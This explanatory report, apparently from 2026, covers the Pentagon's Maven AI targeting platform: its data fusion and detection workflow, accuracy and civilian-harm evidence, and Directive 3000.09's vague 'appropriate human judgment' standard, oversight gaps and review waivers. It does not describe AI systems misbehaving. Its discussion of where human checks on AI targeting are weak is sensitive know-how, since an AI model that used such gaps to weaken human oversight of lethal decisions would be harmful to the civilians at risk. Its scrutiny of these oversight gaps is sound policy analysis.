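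The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, first tried the platform in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, write that the test "did not go especially well". By 2022 the platform was central to the corps' targeting, and by early 2026 every combatant command (the top level of US operational headquarters) had licences for it.

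On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the Iran war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed in a memo that the platform become a program of record, an acquisition program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. He wrote that this would provide "stable funding", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The memo also moved oversight to Stanley's office, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Neither source mentions any change in what the software may decide.

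Stanley put the number of users at over 50,000 in May. CSIS had estimated roughly 80,000 by taking the 20,000 users of May 2025 and assuming the number doubled every six months, as Palantir claims. Growth has probably been slower than that.

### How a target moves through Maven

Suppose the enemy radar is back on its hill above the coast, and the staff are looking for it with Maven.

The platform first brings the data together. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024 and has added more since. These sources include drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Analysts used to collect such material from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. Cukor estimated that they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

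Computer-vision models search the images. When a model finds a shape that resembles an antenna beside a truck, it draws a yellow box around the shape and labels it. An analyst can confirm or correct the label, but no one has to request the search.

The detection then appears on a map, where the analyst can compare it with other evidence, such as an intercepted radar signal from the same hill. This step, which the military calls fusion, helps because different sensors fail in different ways. A plywood antenna might fool a camera, but it wouldn't emit a radar signal. The map also shows friendly forces and what the military knows about civilians nearby, but a farmhouse will be missing if no one has recorded it.

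If the analyst selects the radar, Maven can build the target folder, share it with other headquarters and help the staff prioritize the radar against other candidates. An algorithm then proposes aircraft or missiles for the strike and ranks them by time, distance and fuel. This is a narrower job than weaponeering, which here means working out which weapon would destroy the control cabin without wrecking the farmhouse. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can do weaponeering reliably, and leave it to experienced people.

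In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result on a video feed. For Army artillery, once a person has approved, Maven sends the target data and firing order to the guns' control system. Stanley said in March that staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. This automation comes after the human decision and mostly prevents retyping and the mistakes it causes.

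Air strikes still involve far more manual work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that staff recently coordinated the joint list of air targets mostly in spreadsheets and slides, and that copies at different commands stopped matching. If analysts move a building to the no-strike list but another headquarters plans from an outdated copy, aircraft may bomb the building. Better software could prevent that mistake without needing to recognise objects in images.

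### What language models add

A computer-vision model turns an image into a label, such as "truck". A large language model works mainly with text and can answer questions in ordinary English, summarise reports or draft possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. An analyst might ask which radars have moved since Monday and get an answer without opening each file.

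CSIS describes several language-model tools in Maven, including assistants that users can set up for a particular job and a library of rules for sharing intelligence with allies. Much of its evidence comes from Palantir's documents and demonstrations, and a 2023 demonstration showed features that were only planned. It is therefore uncertain how many of these tools staff used in the Iran war, or for which decisions. Ranking aircraft for a strike is a separate function, which CSIS does not attribute to a language model.

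A language model may mistranslate a message or make up a fact, which is a different kind of error from a vision model mistaking a bus for a missile launcher. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, gives an Israeli example in the Democracy Now! interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. Software translating intercepted Arabic confused a word for "payment" with "payload", and people were put on a target list as a result, though somebody caught the mistake.

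The Pentagon also wants to use language models for larger-scale planning. In March 2025, its Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project led by the company Scale AI to help headquarters draft campaign plans and test them in simulated wars.

#### Claude and Grok

Anthropic's Claude was the first leading commercial model on the Pentagon's classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. It supplied Maven's language functions when the Iran war began. Separate vision models find and label objects in the images. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

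The evidence for Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, comes from an environmental lawsuit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act over gas turbines at a data centre. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed on 15 June, that the suit threatened the power supply for AI that supports military operations. Stanley supported the motion with a sworn statement.

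Press accounts disagree about whether the statement credits Grok or the Maven Smart System with enabling US forces to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP story published by Space War, attributes this to Maven. So does the text of eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, despite its headline. Common Dreams attributes it to Grok.

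The timing suggests that Maven was used in the strikes, probably with little or no help from Grok. US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), so the 96 hours were very likely the first four days of the war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that the department was "single-threaded on one vendor" for such models and could not easily switch on others. After the war had begun, CSIS still didn't know whether any other company's model would run in Maven. Grok was in use there by mid-June.

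Stanley also had a reason to stress Grok's importance, because the government was defending Grok's power supply. His statement did not name any of the targets, according to Common Dreams, even though more than 120 House Democrats had asked in March what role AI played in choosing the targets, including the school in Minab.

### How many targets?

The published figures on Maven's scale count different things.

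| Figure | When | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 people, against more than 2,000 | Army exercises in the early 2020s, against the 2003 Iraq war | Staff in a targeting cell | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco; CSIS |
| 1,000 a day, then 5,000 | Before and after language models; reported May 2026 | Targets the system could process | GZERO Media |
| 1,000 in 24 hours | First day of the Iran war | Targets struck | Bloomberg Government |
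| 2,000 in 96 hours | Probably the first four days | Targets struck, with about one munition each | Space War |
| Upwards of 13,000 | From February to mid-May 2026 | Targets struck | Stanley |

The figure of 5,000 targets a day causes the most confusion. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, writes that computer vision took US forces from "hitting under a hundred targets a day to a thousand", and that language models raised the number to 5,000. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, likewise says the United States can "identify and hit" 5,000 a day.

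The record of the Iran war doesn't support a figure of 5,000 strikes a day. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. At 5,000 a day, they would have finished in under three days. "Processed" is therefore a safer word than "struck". Aircraft, crews and munitions also limit how many targets a force can hit, and faster software doesn't increase the supply of any of them.

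The 5,000 figure may be an estimate of capacity that later accounts reported as a daily total. CSIS traces the gain from language models to an anonymous official at the geospatial agency, who told Manson that the models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Multiplying a starting point of 100 targets by ten and then by five gives exactly 5,000.

The starting point of fewer than 100 is also a doubtful measure of what US forces could strike without AI. Admiral Cooper described the opening of the Iran war as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq. If he was comparing targets, US forces in 2003 hit about 500 a day without Maven. Planners had months to prepare that list, so the figure of fewer than 100 may cover only targets that staff found and developed during operations. Either way, AI can't explain the whole difference between 100 and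 1,000.

The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is better supported, because researchers studied the corps' work directly. The team of 20 matched the performance of the 2003 cell that handled urgent targets, which many regard as the most efficient in US history. But the team was working in an exercise and the cell in a war, and the team also had the benefit of twenty years of ordinary improvements in computers and communications. The result shows that labour was saved, but not that the targets were better chosen.

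Hudson (2026) makes a much broader claim in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writing that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The source of the total is unclear, because the Reuters article he cites for it is from 20 March, when the campaign was little more than half over. "Supported" could also mean anything from finding the target to displaying it on a map.

Claims about speed also vary. Stanley wrote that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and on the next page that synchronising targeting in the Middle East had gone from taking weeks to taking hours. Hvylya reports that one cell can now detect and strike a target within minutes. These times are probably for three different tasks: seconds for a single search or draft, minutes for a strike on one target, and hours for many staffs to agree on a plan.

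### How accurate are the detections?

The best-known accuracy test is from the XVIII Airborne Corps. Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that people there correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only about 30% in snow.

Models' success rate similarly fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the unfamiliar surroundings of the Philippines, where people walked against jungle instead of dust, according to *The world this wiki*, an online collection of notes that points readers to Manson's book. The wiki gives no dates, but the Afghan result presumably predates the US withdrawal in 2021. Training one algorithm took about 10,000 accurately labelled images, so adapting to a new theatre was slow. In Ukraine, Maven still produced about ten false detections per square kilometre long after it was introduced there.

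False detections can matter more than the headline accuracy figure. Suppose analysts search 50 square kilometres that contain 20 tanks. If the software detects 60% of the tanks, it finds 12. If it also makes ten false detections per square kilometre, it draws 500 boxes around other things, so about 2% of the 512 boxes would contain a tank. This example combines results from different tests and doesn't estimate Maven's real performance, but it shows that software described as "60% accurate" can be wrong about most of the objects it marks. The results then depend heavily on the person who checks the boxes. GZERO Media reports that one Army targeter, sceptical at first, told Manson he ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept".

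A wrong box may be more serious when the same models run inside a weapon. *The world this wiki* names two weapons that use Maven's algorithms, a loitering munition called Goalkeeper and an explosive jet ski called Whiplash.

No comparable test results from 2025 or 2026 seem to be public, though today's vision models are probably better than those behind the 2024 report. Stanley told Congress in May that advanced AI can sift data "often more accurately" than any analyst alone, but he gave no numbers. In her interview, Khlaaf put the "baseline accuracy and reliability" of military AI at 30 to 60% and compared its use to indiscriminate targeting. She didn't name a test, and her range matches Maven's old results for tanks, so it may not be new evidence. Her comparison also assumes that the people checking the output catch few errors.

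#### When a correct detection isn't enough

Even perfect detection would not settle the hardest question, which is whether the people detected are legitimate targets. Shabibi reports that during the October 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near his compound in Syria that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

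Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not show whether the men inside were fighters. The case would still count as a success in a score of how accurately Maven detects vehicles.

Civilian deaths would be a better test, but the figures are hard to interpret. Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived and 153 in the two years after, while the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths rose faster than strikes, from about 39 per 100 strikes to about 52. But shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the earlier requirement of near certainty for strikes there. That change could account for much of the rise. The figures don't support the claim that AI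 made strikes more precise, nor do they show that it made them worse.

The US military may not know which of its strikes used AI. In February 2024 a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military later accepted that it had killed him by mistake and sent his family condolences. Around the time of the strike, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that "we've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats", as quoted in Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. When reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes, according to Airwars. Without records of which strikes used AI, nobody can calculate an error rate for AI-assisted strikes or compare it with the rate for other strikes.

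### The tools in practice, according to their critics and advocates

Two publications from the summer of 2026 describe these tools very differently. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional strike from the first alert. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use Maven as a model to explain how AI could speed up ammunition supply and air strike planning.

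In the Airwars story, an algorithm flags trucks at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a message, and software translates part of it as "launching soon". The duty translator is away. A second system matches the phone to a man named Christo, and a third rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, high enough to count him as a member. An analyst has three minutes to review his posts, contacts and camera sightings, but runs out of time and confirms the score. A drone's software then identifies boxes and "military-aged males", and the analyst recommends a strike.

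The story's main argument is about chains of algorithms. If the site alert, the translation, the phone match, the score and the object recognition were each right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all five would be right only 59% of the time. In reality, a good translation might expose a bad score, or a careful analyst might stop the process. But in the story, each output makes the next look more convincing, so the evidence seems to the analyst to be mounting.

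The story is only a partial guide to American practice. Airwars doesn't base it on any one country's procedure, though it says that advanced militaries use the technology. The object recognition, merged data and short time for review match what is known of Maven, but the published accounts of Maven describe no system that scores residents.

*Beyond Targeting* is closer to real US procedure, but much of it concerns software that doesn't exist yet, and it gives no accuracy measurements. Alongside its proposals, the paper warns that classifiers can report a wrong answer with high confidence, that staff may stop cross-checking because they assume the system has already done so, and that commanders may cut people and time from decisions once the software seems capable. It predicts that the effect on civilians will depend largely on the quality of implementation and human oversight.

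The two accounts differ most on how people use the time that AI saves. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that staff planning ammunition could use it either to respond faster or to consider the alternatives for longer. In the Airwars story, the commanders use all of it to move faster, and Christo's analyst gets three minutes.

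## What does Pentagon autonomy policy require of human judgment?

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to make weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it doesn't define "appropriate". Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each strike.

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update, due in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it, so the 2023 text is the version to apply for now.

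### How the directive classifies weapons

Pentagon policy classifies a weapon by who selects its targets, not by how advanced its software is. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A homing missile is semi-autonomous if an operator picks its target, even though it steers itself to that target.

A specific target group has to be a particular set of objects, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of object. A loitering munition is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it after the one radar in a valley, but autonomous if the operator sends it to attack any radar of that model along the coast.

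The autonomous category includes *operator-supervised* weapons, which a person can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Adding an abort button therefore doesn't make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) obscures this by contrasting supervised weapons with autonomous ones.

### No requirement for a human in the loop

With an operator-supervised weapon, the person is on the loop rather than in it. The directive also allows weapons that nobody supervises, if senior officials approve them. A Pentagon official was therefore wrong to tell NOTUS in June that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop." The phrase does not appear in the text.

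The human-judgment clause requires much less than the official suggested. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise judgment over the use of force in general, not over each target. Because the clause includes commanders, the judgment can come from someone who decided to launch the weapon an hour before it found a target. According to the Congressional Research Service, the clause requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it.

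Suppose a commander knows that a stretch of coast is empty apart from enemy air defences. She sends a munition to search ten square kilometres of it for 40 minutes and attack any radar it finds. Nobody checks the radar before the munition attacks, but she may still have exercised an appropriate level of judgment, because she chose the place, the time and the kind of target, and knew that only air defences were there.

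A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. It doesn't require approval of each target either.

The Pentagon's autonomy directive only sets out which weapon systems need an extra level of review, according to Lawfare, which reports a widespread but mistaken belief, even inside the Pentagon, that it bans autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official who worked on the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reports.

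Just Security comes close to the same mistake when it suggests that the directive, read naturally, means the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon. That may be true, and no report contradicts it, but the text can't prove it, because officials could approve such a weapon under the directive without announcing it.

### What the designers and testers have to show

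The directive's technical requirements are more specific than its human-judgment clause, and they apply to semi-autonomous weapons too. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. Operators must also have clear feedback on the system's status and a clear procedure for switching its functions on and off.

These rules matter for any system in which AI acts and a person monitors it, but they set no minimum time for an operator to react and no limit on how many weapons one operator may watch. A trained operator could therefore have only four seconds to stop an attack, even with a display that meets every interface rule.

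Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, for example by putting out decoys, and must look for unexpected behaviour. If engineers change the software, testers must run more tests to make sure that the safety features still work. If the weapon needs senior approval, testers must also show, before it enters service, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

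This testing is meant to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The Department of Defense explains in its definition of failure that this doesn't mean seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". But "acceptable" has no numerical definition, so the test standard depends on the judgment of the people who apply it.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, in addition to the ordinary acquisition process. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before operational use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition.

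At the development stage, these officials check whether the design allows human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and keeps attacks within the intended time and area. Before fielding, they check test results, training and controls, and confirm that lawyers have completed a legal review. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment requires a new review.

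Horowitz pointed out in 2023 that early research falls outside the approval process. But putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding, so the Pentagon can't avoid the second approval, which is required before fielding, by calling a weapon used in a real war an experiment.

Some weapons are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people
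- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers

The defensive exemptions cover the Phalanx gun in its usual role, but not a munition that searches for radars on enemy territory, even with an operator watching. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's testing, interface and human-judgment requirements.

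A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the review if its autonomous mode falls outside these exemptions. Regional commanders also need specific permission to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. Drones such as the Altius can work with or without an operator's approval, but a commander would need such permission to stop requiring that approval for each attack, even during a war.

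In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The human-judgment clause, the general testing requirements and the separate legal review requirement still apply, but the waiver removes the main point at which officials outside the weapon's program must decide whether the weapon meets them. Since the 2026 defence authorisation act, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of each waiver.

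Without a count of approvals and refusals, the public can't tell how strict the reviews are or whether they have ever stopped a weapon. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the process for "any particular weapon system", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Little had changed by June 2026, when DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive.

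### Why "appropriate"?

The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government called it a "flexible term" and argued that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context. According to the paper, the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

A single fixed level of human control would not suit every weapon. If a sailor had to approve every burst from the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, the gun would react too slowly to stop them. But if policy allowed every weapon as much freedom as the Phalanx, munitions could attack vehicles near houses with only a few seconds for anyone to object.

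Critics reply that the word "appropriate" can't constrain anyone if it is undefined. Just Security points out that the standard has no formal or agreed definition, and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) judges the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns that these weapons raise. If the officials who want a weapon also decide what "appropriate" means, they can set the required level of human judgment at whatever the weapon provides.

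The critics are largely right about the word "appropriate", but the directive also constrains weapons in ways that don't depend on it. For example, a munition that keeps searching outside its assigned area violates a specific rule. The directive also makes named officials responsible for approving weapons, so they may refuse one they would be embarrassed to defend. But these checks depend on how well the officials do their work, which outsiders can't inspect.

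The need for flexibility does not prevent a policy from specifying the level of human judgment required in each context. The drafters did this in the exemptions, which specify the kind of target, the purpose of the defence and the need for supervision. They could have been equally specific about attacks on land near civilians, for example by requiring an operator to look at each target, but they chose to leave those cases to the reviewers.

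### The British standard and meaningful human control

Britain uses similar language. In 2022 its Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision, or limits that people set beforehand. The ministry also said it opposed systems that lack meaningful human involvement from design through use.

The best argument for the British standard is that it keeps the flexibility of the American one and adds a minimum. An American official could in theory argue that the appropriate level of human judgment in some setting is close to none, while a British official would have to point to some meaningful involvement. The minimum is low, however, because a commander can meet it by setting limits in advance. The commander who sent a munition to search an empty coast would probably meet both standards.

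Britain and the United States differ more in their plans. Britain has said it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any. According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do.

*Meaningful human control* is a stricter standard, which requires people to understand and be able to direct each use of force. The best argument for it is that facts change between a plan and an attack. A commander may know at noon that a valley is empty, but a family may shelter there at four. Someone who examines the attack just before it happens has a chance of noticing them.

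The standard's weakness is that, read strictly, it would rule out defensive uses such as a ship's gun in automatic mode. Supporters can answer that a crew controls the gun if it sets tight limits for a few minutes, but that reading makes the standard much like the British one. Just Security describes the term and its American counterpart as equally ambiguous.

Meaningful human control is a better standard than the American one for a mobile target on land near houses, though not for missile defence, because there is often time to look at such a target and an outdated judgment could kill someone. A person can use the software's output and still examine the target, so the US argument that automated targeting can be more accurate and spare civilians doesn't weaken the case for human control there.

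### Targeting software falls largely outside the directive

These requirements apply only to weapons. The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and the usual reading puts decision-support systems such as Maven in that group. On that reading, the directive doesn't require an under secretary to approve Maven, and its interface and testing rules don't cover it.

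The directive's 2023 text has specific testing rules for AI inside weapons, but it doesn't cover AI that runs elsewhere and recommends targets to people. NOTUS overstates this gap when it reports that the directive doesn't cover the use and testing of AI.

The directive treats the same software differently depending on where it runs. If a vision model inside a loitering munition identifies a radar, the model is part of a weapon and testers must check it under the directive. If the same model runs on a server and marks the radar on a headquarters map, the directive doesn't apply. Yet a mistake on the server could do more damage. A munition that mistakes a weather station for a radar destroys only that station, while a wrong label in a shared database can mislead every unit that uses it.

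The distinction between choosing targets and recommending them made more sense in 2012, when people worried about weapons that chose their own targets. Recommendations were safer because a person still had to act on them. That safeguard weakens as software produces more recommendations than people can study.

Other rules still apply to targeting software. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the defense secretary adopted in 2020, cover all the department's systems. They require staff to remain responsible for how AI is used, to understand it well enough, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. But the principles are broad, and they don't require three senior officials to sign off on a particular system, as the directive does.

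CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, proposes closing the gap by defining autonomous weapon systems to include software that commands weapons, if the software can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Bondar and Mande point out that the existing test already depends on what a system does, not what it is made of.

They are right about software that sends orders directly to weapons, because a program that picks targets and launches drones at them does the same thing as a drone that picks its own target. But their definition would not clearly cover Maven, because a person still orders the attack. Elsewhere they say the directive should apply to any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would cover far more software, including some that only makes recommendations. The narrower definition would close the gap for future systems but not for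 the ones US forces use now.

The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change", which supports the view that the current text doesn't cover mission planning.

### Applying the directive to the revised doctrine

The reported passage on AI that starts actions could refer to staff work, nominating targets by default, or attacks. The directive treats these very differently.

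The Pentagon's autonomy policy would apply to almost no staff work unless that work involves armed drones. If AI steers an armed drone towards a suspicious signal but an operator selects every target, the drone counts as semi-autonomous, so it would have to meet the testing and interface rules but wouldn't need senior review.

If AI nominates targets unless someone objects, the nominating software would also not need senior review, and the weapon's status would depend on what happens after the nomination. If the target is a radar, and an officer looks at the nomination and orders the strike, the guided bomb that hits the radar is semi-autonomous and the strike complies with the policy without senior review.

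The policy is hard to apply when an officer approves a plan containing forty targets that nobody examined. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", which is close to what software does when it adds a radar to a strike plan. A weapon is semi-autonomous only if the operator keeps control over target selection. The officer arguably kept control, because he could have deleted any of the forty targets. The department's directive has no rule on whether leaving a target in the plan counts as selecting it.

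The directive's vocabulary doesn't fit this situation well. It defines an "operator" as someone who operates a platform or weapon system, which describes a pilot but not obviously a targeting officer at headquarters. The pilot may release a bomb on coordinates without knowing how the target got onto the list. Each person and machine could meet the rules that apply to them while the whole process still worked much like an autonomous weapon, and nothing in the directive would clearly require senior officials to review that process.

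AI that starts an attack would need review in most cases. A munition that selects an enemy radar and dives at it unless an operator stops it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon with a purpose other than local defence. Officials could approve it, but they would have to do so before development and again before use. It wouldn't automatically have to stop if it lost its radio link, as long as it could still complete the attack within the time and area its commander intended. A system that jams the radar could be exempt from review, and so could one that shoots down a missile fired at a ship.

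The directive wouldn't rule out "fully autonomous systems" either, whatever the drafters meant by the term. Unsupervised weapons would need the same approvals, though officials might find it harder to conclude that they allow enough human judgment.

The directive also instructs the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to publish joint doctrine for bringing autonomous weapons into operations, "in accordance with this directive". Before a weapon enters service, reviewing officials must check that its doctrine, training and controls allow appropriate human judgment. New targeting doctrine wouldn't replace the review, but it could help a later weapon pass by describing how people are supposed to monitor it. Whether the drafters intended this is unknown.

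### Trump's order to update the directive

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026, about two months after the Pentagon approved the revised doctrine and three weeks before Bloomberg reported it. The memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. It also replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security.

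The order leaves the content of the update fairly open. The new text must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and must fit the memorandum's wider aims, which include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and testing systems rigorously. An official could cite rapid deployment as a reason to shorten the senior review, or rigorous testing as a reason to keep it.

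The memorandum requires AI to be controllable but doesn't contain the phrase "human judgment". The White House defines controllable as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", which is close to the doctrine's reported wording about human monitoring. The definition doesn't require that anyone be able to correct a mistake before a missile hits.

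The controllability requirement applies to all AI that national security agencies adopt, including targeting software. Trump also ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems, again due within 90 days. Officials could therefore use that policy to regulate decision-support systems without changing the directive's definition of a weapon.

Critics expected the update to weaken the safeguards. Three months before the order, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful limits of its own. That inference is uncertain, because the Pentagon could refuse to let a supplier set limits and still keep its own. But the dispute does show that it wanted the option of using AI in ways Anthropic's limits ruled out.

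Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned in a letter on 12 June that an accident could lead other countries to restrict US access to bases or airspace, and that adversaries might trigger one by manipulating systems the Pentagon had fielded hastily. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by targeting recommendations. He thus assumed that recommendations can also kill people, a risk largely outside the scope of the 2023 directive.

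Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliable weapons, and that the 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that don't hit their own troops, but less incentive to prevent software from occasionally putting the wrong building on a target list, especially if nobody traces the error back to the software.

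Just Security still described the update as pending on 24 July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. By law, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. If it met the deadline, Congress should have been notified by early October, but the notice need not be public. The Pentagon cleared the 2023 text for public release, but Trump ordered a classified annex to his memorandum, and officials could put some of the new rules on AI there.

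## What does the law of war require of the people who approve a strike?

The law of war gives the people who approve a strike three main duties. They may aim only at military targets (distinction), may not attack if they expect excessive harm to civilians (proportionality), and must do what is practically possible to reduce civilian harm (precautions). None of these rules mentions AI or requires a person to approve each shot, but they require people to make certain judgments before an attack.

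### A clinic next to the radar

Suppose the enemy radar is back on its hill, and a village clinic now stands 40 metres away.

Under the principle of *distinction*, an object is a lawful target, or "military objective", if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A military radar meets this test by its nature, as tanks and warships do, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The clinic is a civilian object, so nobody may aim at it. If one generator powers both, it is probably a lawful target, but only because the radar depends on it.

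To judge *proportionality*, attackers compare the civilian harm they expect with the "concrete and direct" military advantage they anticipate. The law gives no formula for weighing the two. The clinic might hold 60 people at noon but only six at 2 a.m. Destroying the radar might save several bomber crews tonight, but achieve little next week if a neighbouring radar covers the same water by then. An officer might therefore be right to approve a strike tonight but wrong to approve it at noon next week. Foreseeable indirect harm counts too, such as the death of a patient whose equipment loses power.

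*Precautions* require staff to check that the object is a radar and find out what stands around it. They must choose a weapon and method that spare the clinic as far as possible, perhaps a small warhead on the control cabin. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit. If attacking an isolated relay mast would offer a similar military advantage, they must attack the mast instead. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. These duties apply only as far as they are feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

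### Which of these duties bind the United States?

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States signed but never ratified, sets out these duties in the most detail. The main duties still bind the United States under customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them legally binding.

| Duty | Treaty text | What binds the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives | Additional Protocol I, Articles 48 and 52 | Custom |
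| Don't attack if expected civilian harm is excessive | Additional Protocol I, Articles 51 and 57 | Custom |
| Take feasible precautions | Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Custom, though states differ on details |
| Spare civilian hospitals | Fourth Geneva Convention, Article 18 | Treaty |
| Apply all three main duties to landmines | Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Article 3 | Treaty |
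| Review new weapons | Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | Pentagon policy; states dispute whether custom requires it |

Customary law leaves more room for national interpretation than a treaty. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a person or building is civilian. Until 2023, the Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's main legal guide for its personnel, denied that customary law contained this presumption. Critics writing in Just Security called that statement "deeply troubling and inaccurate".

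The Pentagon changed its position in July 2023. Its general counsel, Caroline Krass, explained in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) that its staff now have a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The new text, quoted by Lawfare, requires them to decide in good faith on the information available at the time and to take feasible precautions to verify the target. They may still attack if some doubt remains. If an analyst can't tell whether a building beside a radar is a clinic or a barracks, the officer approving the strike must treat it as a clinic until some evidence indicates that it isn't.

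### Can a weapon itself be unlawful?

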